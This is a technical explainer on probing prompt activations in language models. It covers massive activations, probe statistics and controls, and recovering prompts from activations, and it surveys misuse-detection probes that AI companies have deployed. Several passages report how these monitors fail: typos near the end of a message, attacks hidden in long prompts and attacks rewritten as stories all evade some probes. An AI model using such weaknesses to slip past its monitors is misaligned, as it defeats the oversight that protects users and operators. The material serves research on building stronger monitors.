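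1. The first token can attend only to itself. The softmax weight is therefore 1 in every head, and attention reduces to a fixed linear map that is the same for every prompt. This map pushes the vector towards one particular direction.
2. An early MLP block responds very strongly to that direction. Its output grows roughly with the square of the match, and it writes huge values into a few coordinates. In Llama 2 7B this happens in layer 2 of 32, and in Qwen3 8B in layer 7 of 36.
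3. Later blocks only add to the residual stream, and their contributions to these coordinates are hundreds of times smaller, so the huge values persist.
4. One or a few blocks near the end write values of similar size and opposite sign, which brings the vector back to a normal length.

Almost any token develops massive activations in first position. When Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models there, at least 98% developed them in each model. Full stops and line breaks sometimes develop them later in the prompt too, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

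Massive activations also help produce attention sinks. Before each attention block, the model rescales every vector to a standard size. When a few coordinates are enormous, rescaling shrinks the rest to almost nothing, so the result is nearly the same vector in every prompt. The token's key is then nearly constant too, and many heads learn queries that match it. Because attention weights must sum to one, a head with no useful information to copy from other tokens can put its weight on this token, whose value vector is close to zero. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the link in Llama 3 8B by removing the first MLP block's output at the first token. The share of heads that used the first token as a sink fell from at least 85% to zero.

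Other 2026 studies agree on where the jump happens but differ on the details. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, locate it in one layer per model and find that the normalisation before the MLP block contributes to it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894. At the first token in their example, its value was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2. When they fed the block random vectors, they got massive activations if the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in either of two others. They also found that a simplification in Sun and colleagues' mathematical account holds approximately in only one of the six models they tested.

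*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that training produces such large values because they help regulate it. A token that many later tokens attend to also receives gradients from them, and the rescaling step makes the gradient smaller when the token's vector is larger. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, add that weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, limits the values' growth. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that removing weight decay raised the largest value in a 7-billion-parameter model from 3,818 to 12,275.

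None of this holds for every model, so an analyst has to check each one. McClendon and colleagues found that the affected coordinates change with the random seed of the training run, and that the sink is not always at the first position. They locate it by looking for the largest activations. Sinks can also exist without massive activations. In Sun and colleagues' model, an extra normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation to 520 but left sinks almost as common as before. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), gated attention, which lets the model scale down attention's output, weakens both sinks and massive activations.

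### What one outlier does to the statistics

In a simplified example, each token's vector has two coordinates. The first is the one with massive activations, and the second is +10 for rivers and −10 for finance. Prompt A is about a river and prompt B is about a loan. Each prompt has ten tokens, and the first token's vector is (1000, 0) in both.

| | Mean of all ten tokens | Mean without the first |
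|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (100, 9) | (0, 10) |
| Prompt B | (100, −9) | (0, −10) |
| Cosine similarity of A and B | 0.98 | −1 |

The two prompts' means look nearly identical when the first token is included, but are exact opposites when it is excluded. Subtracting one mean from the other would still recover the topic if the prompts were equally long, because the outlier would cancel. But if prompt B had 20 tokens, its mean would be (50, −9.5), and the difference between the means would be (50, 18.5), which mostly reflects length.

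The first token also distorts principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the leading direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length, where M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. In prompt A, M is 1,000,000 and R is 900, so the leading direction accounts for at least 99.9%. Subtracting the mean first, as principal component analysis normally does, helps little here. A plot of the first two components would show one distant point and a tight cluster.

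The simplest fix is to discard the first token (position 0). Dunefsky and colleagues did this when they searched 10,000 text samples for passages that scored high on their countdown probes, because the probes gave anomalously high readings at the start-of-text token. Their filter kept any passage with at least one token above a threshold, so this token alone could have filled the results with irrelevant passages. Where delimiters also develop massive activations, it is safer to plot the norm at every position and exclude all outliers. Scaling every vector to the same length before averaging also works, although the first token still contributes one uninformative vector.

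### A worked case: evaluation awareness

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) shows how much can depend on the readout. The researchers tested whether models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work, in which the same task appears either to come from a real user or to be part of an evaluation. At each layer, they averaged the differences between the paired activations at the last prompt token to get a direction. A prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with this direction, and a higher score means more like ordinary use. They tested the scores on 100 real ChatGPT conversations and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated this with ten different samples.

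In all six models, the best layer exceeded 0.7 AUROC. In Nemotron3-49B, only the earliest layers did, so Heidari and colleagues added a second readout for that model, averaged over all prompt tokens.

| Nemotron3-49B, AUROC | Earliest layers | Middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | about 0.8 | about 0.5 |
| Mean over all prompt tokens | 0.55–0.6 | about 0.3 |

With an AUROC of 0.3, the probe usually ranks a benchmark prompt as more like ordinary use than a real conversation is. Reversing the sign would give 0.7. Heidari and colleagues argue that the separation is real but its sign depends on the benchmark. When they set a decision threshold using two other benchmarks, accuracy on MASK fell below chance. They suggest that Nemotron's later training may have spread the signal over more tokens.

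That is possible, but the averaged readout is weak evidence for it. A direction that means "evaluation" on one benchmark and "ordinary use" on another may reflect some other difference between the datasets, and prompt length is an obvious candidate. The mean includes the first token, and if that token has a massive activation, its share of the average shrinks as the prompt gets longer. If the probe direction overlaps with the coordinates of that massive activation, the score will depend on prompt length. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of prompts differ in length, topic and style. Repeating the average without position 0, on prompts matched for length, would test this explanation. The early-layer result at the last token also needs caution, because a signal that disappears after a few layers may come from surface features such as formatting.

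The first token may also affect their steering experiments, because they scaled each steering vector by the average size of activations over all positions, including the first. Sun and colleagues found massive activations for 99.9% of possible first tokens in Qwen3 8B, one of the models used in those experiments. Massive activations raise the average, so a steering strength of 1 may add a much larger vector, relative to an ordinary token's activations, in one model than in another.

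### Choosing a layer

Most studies fit a separate probe at each layer and plot the results. To compare models of different sizes, they use relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe three phases. In roughly the first 20% of layers, tokens exchange information widely. From there to about 85%, massive activations and attention sinks limit the exchange, and in the remaining layers the model refines its prediction. Representations from the middle phase work best for comparing texts, while predicting the next token needs the full depth. But relative depth aligns models only loosely. Massive activations appear at 6% of the depth in Llama 2 7B and at 19% in Qwen3 8B.

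The best layer also depends on the position. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measured how reliably different samples of text give the same concept direction. For English in the smallest model, the last token was most reliable at layer 25 (0.85) and the mean at layer 12 (0.72). For Yoruba in the same model, the mean was more reliable than the last token (0.33 against 0.10). Comparing readouts at one fixed layer can therefore favour whichever readout peaks there. Agarwal chose each model's layer by the performance of the plain mean, to avoid favouring the eventual winner. This could have favoured the mean, but the ranking of rules and concepts barely changed at other layers.

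High probe accuracy at a layer doesn't show that the model still uses the information there. In Dunefsky and colleagues' experiment, replacing the activation at "-word" had a strong effect up to layer 18 and almost none afterwards. A probe on layer 30 might still find the sentence length at that token, but the model would no longer be using it there.

### Selection bias over layers and positions

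A sweep produces many results, and the best of many results is partly luck. The size of the effect is easy to estimate. For a probe that has learned nothing, the standard error of the AUROC on n₁ positive and n₂ negative examples is

```
SE = sqrt( (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂) )
```

With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, the AUROC of a score with no signal has a standard deviation of 0.041 around 0.5. If an analyst tries 60 layers and their errors are independent, the best layer will score about 0.59 on average even if none carries any signal. Trying five positions at each layer gives 300 combinations, and the best will score about 0.62 on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it grows if the analyst also counts scores below 0.5 as successes with the sign reversed.

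In a real example, Heidari and colleagues tested whether a prompt's probe score predicts how strongly the model's answer mentions being tested, and took the highest correlation over all layers. This was 0.188 for Qwen3-32B and 0.159 for Olmo3-7B, while random directions searched the same way reached 0.134 and 0.124. In the other four models, random directions did better than the probe. Without this baseline, a correlation of 0.15 at the best layer could have been mistaken for a real relationship. Their AUROC results are more reliable because random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer, though choosing the best layer on the test set still inflates the exact figures.

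The main safeguard is to choose tokens and layers on one part of the data and report results on another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) selects the best steering direction on one split and measures its effect on a second. Everything the analyst varied has to be chosen this way, including the layer, position, pooling rule and sign. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes all such choices within the training folds of a cross-validation and keeps each transcript in a single fold. Keeping transcripts whole is essential for token-level data because tokens from the same prompt share most of their context, so a random split of tokens would put near-copies in both the training and test data.

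It also helps to report the settings that perform about as well as the best one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* groups the best setting with every setting within one standard error of it. The study does this for a family of directions, but the method works equally well for layers. Reporting "layers 14 to 22" is usually more honest than reporting "layer 17". Another option is to let the probe combine layers as well as tokens, as *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) does with learned weights. The analyst then doesn't have to pick a layer, but the probe has more parameters to fit, so the analyst needs enough labelled prompts to train them and a separate set for testing.

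## Training and checking probes on prompt activations

After choosing a position and a range of layers, analysts need a rule that turns an activation into an answer, such as whether a prompt is about a river or whether it asks for help with a crime. They usually use a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results.

### From a vector to a score

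Researchers commonly find the weights in one of two ways. Logistic regression searches for the weight vector w and bias b that best predict the labels of the training prompts. The difference-of-means method computes w directly as the average activation of prompts with the property minus the average activation of prompts without it.

```
Logistic probe:       p = σ(w · h + b),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
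                      w and b minimise
                      −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + α |w|²

Difference of means:  w = μ₁ − μ₀
                      score = w · h − w · (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2
```

Here h is the activation, y is 1 for prompts with the property and 0 for the rest, N is the number of prompts, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the two classes. The term with α penalises large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies this loss to the last token of each sentence and tunes α on separate data.

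Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The first is high when "bank" means a riverbank, and the second mostly reflects prompt length.

| Prompt | h | River? | Difference-of-means score | Logistic p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which river bank flooded? | (2, 0) | yes | −5.5 | 0.98 |
| A long question about erosion on the Danube | (2, 8) | yes | 18.5 | 0.98 |
| Which bank failed? | (0, 0) | no | −9.5 | 0.02 |
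| Which bank raised its rates last week? | (0, 2) | no | −3.5 | 0.02 |

The class means are (2, 4) and (0, 1), so the difference-of-means vector w is (2, 3). The midpoint between the means is (1, 2.5), and its dot product with w is 9.5. The first prompt therefore scores 2×2 + 3×0 − 9.5 = −5.5, which is on the wrong side of zero and below the fourth prompt's score. The AUROC is 0.75 because three of the four river–finance pairs are in the right order. The long Danube question increased the direction's weight on length.

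A logistic probe with w = (4, 0) and b = −4 gives length no weight. The first prompt scores 4×2 − 4 = 4, and σ(4) ≈ 0.98. With a weak penalty, training produces a direction close to this one.

Logistic regression, by contrast, can fit chance patterns in the training set when there are few prompts, because real activations have thousands of coordinates. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) treats logistic regression and difference of means as ends of a scale, with a penalty of adjustable strength that pulls the logistic weights towards the difference-of-means direction. More data doesn't always improve that direction. At one position in the study, its score fell from 0.811 to 0.736 as curated data increased.

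### A procedure

1. Collect prompts in pairs that differ in the property and match in topic, length and format.
2. Assign whole topics and whole templates to the training, validation or test set. If "How do I make …?" mostly introduces harmful requests in both training and test data, the probe can score well by recognising the template.
3. Fit a probe at every layer on the training set. Use the validation set to choose the layer, position, penalty and decision threshold.
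4. Score the test set once.
5. Score prompts from a source that contributed nothing to steps 1 to 4.

The number of prompts needed to train a probe depends on the property it detects. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cut the training sets for probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT from 590 examples to 80. AUROC fell by a few hundredths for probes that detect high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but by up to 0.21 for probes that detect whether the assistant had followed an instruction.

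Step 5 often changes the results substantially. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, AUROC was 0.998. When they held out one dataset at a time, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 across five types of probe. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the linear probe's detection rate was 97.4% on familiar datasets and 38.9% on the held-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts.

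Probes need to detect attacks at a low false-positive rate because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is malicious, a probe that flags 1% of harmless prompts raises about 100 false alarms for every attack. The threshold may also not work on new data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) used 100 harmless cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, to set a threshold that should have kept false positives below 10% with 95% confidence, but the rate on the test set was 18.7%. Such guarantees hold only if later cases resemble those used to set the threshold.

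### When the words give the label away

A label such as "harmful" or "about a river" describes the prompt's text, and a few words of that text are often enough to predict the label. Each activation includes its own token's embedding, and *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe can identify the token very accurately in the earliest layers. A probe for harmfulness may therefore succeed by detecting words such as "bomb" and "steal", even if the model has computed nothing about harm. A probe for who is speaking may likewise succeed by detecting template markers that name the speaker.

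Olmo 3 7B is an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Researchers computed difference-of-means directions for harmfulness at 39 of these checkpoints, using harmful prompts in seven categories and harmless everyday instructions. On held-out prompts from the same sources, the directions already reached an AUROC of about 0.9 near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing.

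A linear probe can detect words that predict its label even in the activations of a transformer with random weights. Such a model still gives every token its own vector, and its attention heads still mix those vectors together, so the activations contain a noisy list of the words in the prompt.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. Early AUROC fell to roughly 0.6–0.8 in some categories but stayed near 1 for violence and privacy, so the rewriting had not removed every cue. A stricter test used harmless prompts made by replacing the harmful content in the harmful prompts and keeping the sentence structure. On this test, AUROC was near chance for the untrained model and rose with training, as one would expect if the model were learning about harm. When the researchers also paraphrased the harmless prompts, high early scores returned because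 sentence structure now distinguished them from the harmful ones.

### Controls

The Olmo result suggests the first control, which is to repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. The probe's score on this copy measures how well it can do from the words and the architecture alone. Olmo's public checkpoints make this easy, but an analyst can reinitialise any open model.

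A word-only baseline takes even less compute. The analyst trains a classifier on word counts, or on TF-IDF vectors, which give rare words more weight, and compares its accuracy with the probe's. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) classified questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale of thinking skills. Random guessing would give 16.7% accuracy, but the TF-IDF baseline reached 73%, so a probe with 70% accuracy would have given no evidence about the model's internal processing.

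The comparison is most informative on prompts with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities a query requires, and introduced 220 queries whose surface cues point to the wrong answer.

| Accuracy on all three labels at once | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
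| Short word sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe's lead doubles on the misleading queries, which is good evidence that the activations contain information beyond word choice. But its accuracy falls by a third, so it probably uses surface cues too.

Beating the most common label is a much weaker test than beating a baseline that uses features of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) probed Qwen3-1.7B for whether it would answer correctly. On questions about events before the model's training cutoff, the probe's lead over the majority label largely disappeared against a baseline that used such features. Lexical cues don't explain all of a probe's predictions, though. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), only 5.3% to 7.7% of a relation probe's errors closely matched the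 typical vocabulary of the relation it wrongly predicted. This measure leaves out correct predictions, which may also rely on vocabulary.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, test how much a probe can simply memorise. The analyst gives each word a random label, so that every "bank" might be class 3 and every "river" class 1, and trains the same probe on these labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

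```
selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels
```

Li and Subramani (2025) applied this to 25 models in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. Probes for inflection, such as plural or past tense, were about 90% to 100% accurate in English at almost every layer, with a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 across models and languages. Probes for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", were 80% to 100% accurate in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero. That was almost inevitable, because a word's spelling nearly determines its base form, so the task itself is to memorise words. Small neural networks were less selective than linear probes, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

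When a label applies to a whole prompt, giving each prompt a random label is not a useful control, because nothing the probe learns could carry over to the test set. A better control gives random labels to topics or keywords that occur in both the training and test sets. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) uses a related control. Its main probe separates 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 others using 4,096-dimensional activations, and a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of so few points in so many dimensions. The study therefore trains the same classifier on unrelated topic pairs, such as food and technology. If these probes do equally well, high accuracy on the political prompts shows only that the two groups have different topics.

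Minimal pairs prevent a probe from relying only on which words a prompt contains. "The dog bit the man." and "The man bit the dog." contain the same words, so a classifier that counts words can't tell them apart. A probe that identifies who was bitten from the activation at the full stop must be using word order. At the last word, the probe could read "man" or "dog" directly.

### Injectivity: the activations determine the prompt

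Probing papers often conclude that a model's activations "contain information" about some property. For properties of the prompt, this is almost always true. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts give different activations at the last token:

```
s ≠ s′   implies   r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ),   with probability 1
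```

Here r(s; θ) is the final-layer activation on the last token of prompt s, and θ is the set of trained weights. The theorem covers causal transformers with a finite vocabulary and context length. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. The usual normalisation layers and the GELU activation function meet this condition. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

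The proof has three parts:

1. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw hits with probability zero.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the prompts. For example, a single attention head can copy the first token at which they differ to the last position.
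3. A gradient descent step can stretch and bend the distribution of possible weights but cannot squeeze it onto a set of measure zero, so training preserves the result.

Someone can deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also applies to exact real numbers, while computers round, and it doesn't specify how far apart two activations will be. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. They compared 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found no collisions in any model or layer they tested. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared 343 billion pairs per model in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3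 1B. They found no collisions in this test, or in models compressed to 4-bit or 8-bit weights.

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt from the activations at one layer. Because of the causal mask, the activation at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces it. It then fixes that token and repeats the search at each later position in turn. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T times the vocabulary size in trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to try promising candidates first. On 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds, compared with 3,890 seconds when trying candidates in random order. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position. Recovering the prompt from the last token's activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method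 to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2. At each position, their method adjusts a continuous vector by gradient descent until it reproduces the target activation, then picks a nearby token. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. SIPIT was at least 27 times faster on the same prompts and recovered all of them. An advantage of the slower method is that users can detect its failures, because the reconstructed activations stop matching the targets after a wrong token. Since prompts can be recovered from activations, stored activations need the same protection as the prompts.

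The model computes activations from the prompt, so they can't hold more information about a label than the text does, and injectivity implies that they hold no less. A sufficiently powerful classifier could reconstruct the text and work out the label itself. A linear probe is useful because it can't do this. It tests whether the model has put a property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Li and Subramani found that linear accuracy for a Turkish word's base form fell from 0.95 in early layers to 0.25 in late ones, although injectivity implies that the late layers still determine the word. Even when a linear probe can extract a property, the model may not use that property to produce its reply.

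### Typing errors

Typing errors can change a probe's reading even when they barely affect the meaning the model extracts from the text. David and colleagues replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard and measured the angle between the activations with and without the error. The activation at the misspelled token rotated by 43° to 56° on average in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, while its length stayed about the same. Part of this rotation is expected, because the misspelling produces a different token with a different embedding. The rotation at later tokens fell below 15% of the original within about ten tokens.

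An error near the end of a message can therefore change the score of a probe that reads the token closing the user's turn. If an activation of length R rotates by an angle θ, it moves by 2R sin(θ/2), and a linear probe's score changes by at most that distance times the length of the probe's weight vector w. A typo ten tokens before the closing token rotated its activation by 4.7°. Changing a final question mark to a full stop rotated it by 7.9°, which moved it by 0.14R, and changing the question mark to a slash rotated it by 26.4°, which moved it by 0.46R. For comparison, the activations of two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6° at this token.

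David and colleagues then added an average of 3.3 small errors near the end of each test message. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A more complex classifier at the same token lost just as much, so the token's position caused the loss. The table shows the change in detection rate for different readouts, in percentage points.

| Readout | A few errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
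|---|---|---|
| Closing token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small network on each token, then mean | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Pooling helps with errors in one place, but a plain mean doesn't discount errors spread through the whole message. Training the single-token probe on misspelled prompts recovered most of the loss, up to 93.8%. A better fix was to append a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens to the user's message, read the activation at the end of the suffix, and discard the suffix before the model replies. Detection was then 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on misspelled ones. The effect on activations appeared in all three models, but David and colleagues tested the probes only on Llama. An analyst can check for the problem in any study by adding a typo to the last few words of a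 prompt and scoring it again.

### Numerical differences between training and serving

A deployed model may run with a different batch size or number format from the one used to train the probe, which changes how the hardware rounds. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026) tested the effect of this with 768 probes for sentiment and spam, on three models of four to eight billion parameters. At the last prompt token, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons. Probes that read generated tokens were less stable.

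| Token read | Verdicts that changed between runs | …where the generated text matched | …where it differed | Accuracy where it matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 94.6% |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 91.7% |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 89.5% |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 87.7% |

Rounding can change a probe's verdict by changing which token the model picks when two are almost tied, because the probe is then applied to different text. It rarely changes the verdict directly. With BF16, changing only the batch size made the two runs diverge by token 20 in 25% of cases.

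The last column includes only cases where the text matched, so its drop in accuracy of about seven points from the prompt to token 20 is a separate effect. The labels describe the input, and the model's continuation probably moves on to other topics, so the prompt is the better place to read them.

Overall accuracy understates the instability because verdicts that become wrong offset others that become right. At token 20, accuracy changed by only 0.31 points, while 2.76% of verdicts changed. Both tasks are fairly easy, and Khatri expects verdicts to be less stable in safety monitors that run at low false-positive rates. One configuration failed because Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the 16-bit format FP16 can represent, and became unusable.

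### Probes on live prompts

AI companies now run probes on users' prompts to detect misuse. Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and has since deployed such probes in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports error rates for many designs, including a mean-pooled linear probe and the design the team selected for further tests, which takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

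| Error rate | Linear probe, mean | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
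| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages over tokens. The attacks were short requests hidden in up to a million tokens of code, and in a prompt of that length, a harmful passage of 1,000 tokens would contribute about 0.1% of the mean. Taking a maximum instead fixes this, but some designs that did so flagged over 40% of ordinary long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

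The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language-model classifier. Using the probe for the clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, in which a lightweight first stage passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This arrangement cut computing overhead by a factor of 5.4. Adding linear probes to the external classifiers improved detection further. In earlier work, Anthropic found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model and added almost no computation.

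*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI uses on its Beam model. The probe is a recurrent network of about 350,000 parameters that reads every prompt token and every generated token, updating a running state at each one. The researchers trained it on over a million labelled passages from agent sessions. On test sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% by reading the text. The probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless test sessions, which were deliberately difficult, and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. For isolated requests, language models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

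Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded and escaped detection fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, and most alerts came before the answer began. However, the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe, and at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours.

Running a probe on live traffic slows the model by more than the probe's computation alone would, because each token may have to wait for its score. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a GPU with the model, throughput fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a separate GPU reduced the throughput loss to 0.6%. Khatri's Undercurrent library lets operators avoid the wait by running probes alongside generation. If such a probe falls behind, it skips activations instead of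 delaying the reply, so an operator who needs to block a harmful answer before it starts still has to make the reply wait for the probe.

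## Translating prompt activations into words

A probe can test only for the properties its training labels mark, so an analyst must already suspect that a model represents something before testing for it. Other methods translate an activation into words without requiring the analyst to choose a property in advance. The simplest reuses the model's own output matrix and needs no training, while the most elaborate trains two more language models. More training gives fuller descriptions, but trained methods can also produce words that did not come from the activation.

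### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final step to an activation from an earlier layer:

```
logit lens:  softmax( W_out × Norm( h(l, p) ) )
```

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The analyst reads the top few, which are the tokens the model would predict if every layer above l added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". It plots layers 15 to 30. At the last token, the lower layers in this range give words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

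The words the lens lists at the last prompt position are informative because the model is about to use its prediction there. At earlier positions, the model discards its prediction. At "bank", for example, the lens might list "is", "burst" and "flooded", but the model uses the sense of "bank" when it processes later tokens, and that sense may not resemble any likely next word.

The lens also assumes that every layer encodes information the same way the final layer does, so its output for early layers is often gibberish. The tuned lens, a variant, fixes this by training a linear map for each layer to match the model's final prediction. This improves its predictions of the next token, but the next token is still the wrong target at most prompt positions.

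### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It looks for words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce at any later point, not only at the next token.

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final-layer vector at position t′ when one coordinate of h(l, t) changes slightly. The researchers computed these matrices by backpropagation on 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, then averaged them over all prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards:

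```
J(l) = average of  ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)   over prompts, t, and t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens:  softmax( W_out × Norm( J(l) × h(l, p) ) )
```

This gives one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above. For Gemma 3 4B, it would have 2,560 × 2,560 entries, or about 6.6 million. Replacing J(l) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The averaging matters because a derivative from a single prompt mixes the general effect of a direction with how the model uses it in that one context. On the spider prompt, *J-Space* finds "spiders" at layer 21 and at the top of the list from layer 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens gives a similar result.

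The most relevant result for prompt analysis comes from a message in which a user reports taking Tylenol and then writes "all my pain is gone". The researchers read the activation at "is", before the user had asked for anything. For a standard dose of 1,000 mg, the top words included "safe" and "maximum". For a dangerous overdose of 8,000 mg, they included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The assistant model had therefore distinguished the safe dose from the dangerous one while processing the user's text. The logit lens could easily have missed this, because the natural next word is "gone".

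The researchers also tested whether the model uses such directions. For a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, they swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. On a set of 50 two-step questions, similar swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept in 70% of trials.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) offers partial support from open models. It reports that the lens directions keep their effect across layers, positions and contexts better than random directions do. On one measure, though, principal components did as well as the lens directions in Qwen3-14B after the first five directions.

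The Anthropic researchers list several limits:

- Each direction belongs to a single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by deriving a direction from the text of a whole phrase and comparing it with the activation.
- The output is a list without structure. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear, but the list doesn't show how the model relates them.
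- Roughly the first third of the layers give mostly noise, and some lists in later layers make no sense either.
- The lens covers little of the activation. In the layers they measured, the 25 or so directions that are active at once never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would.

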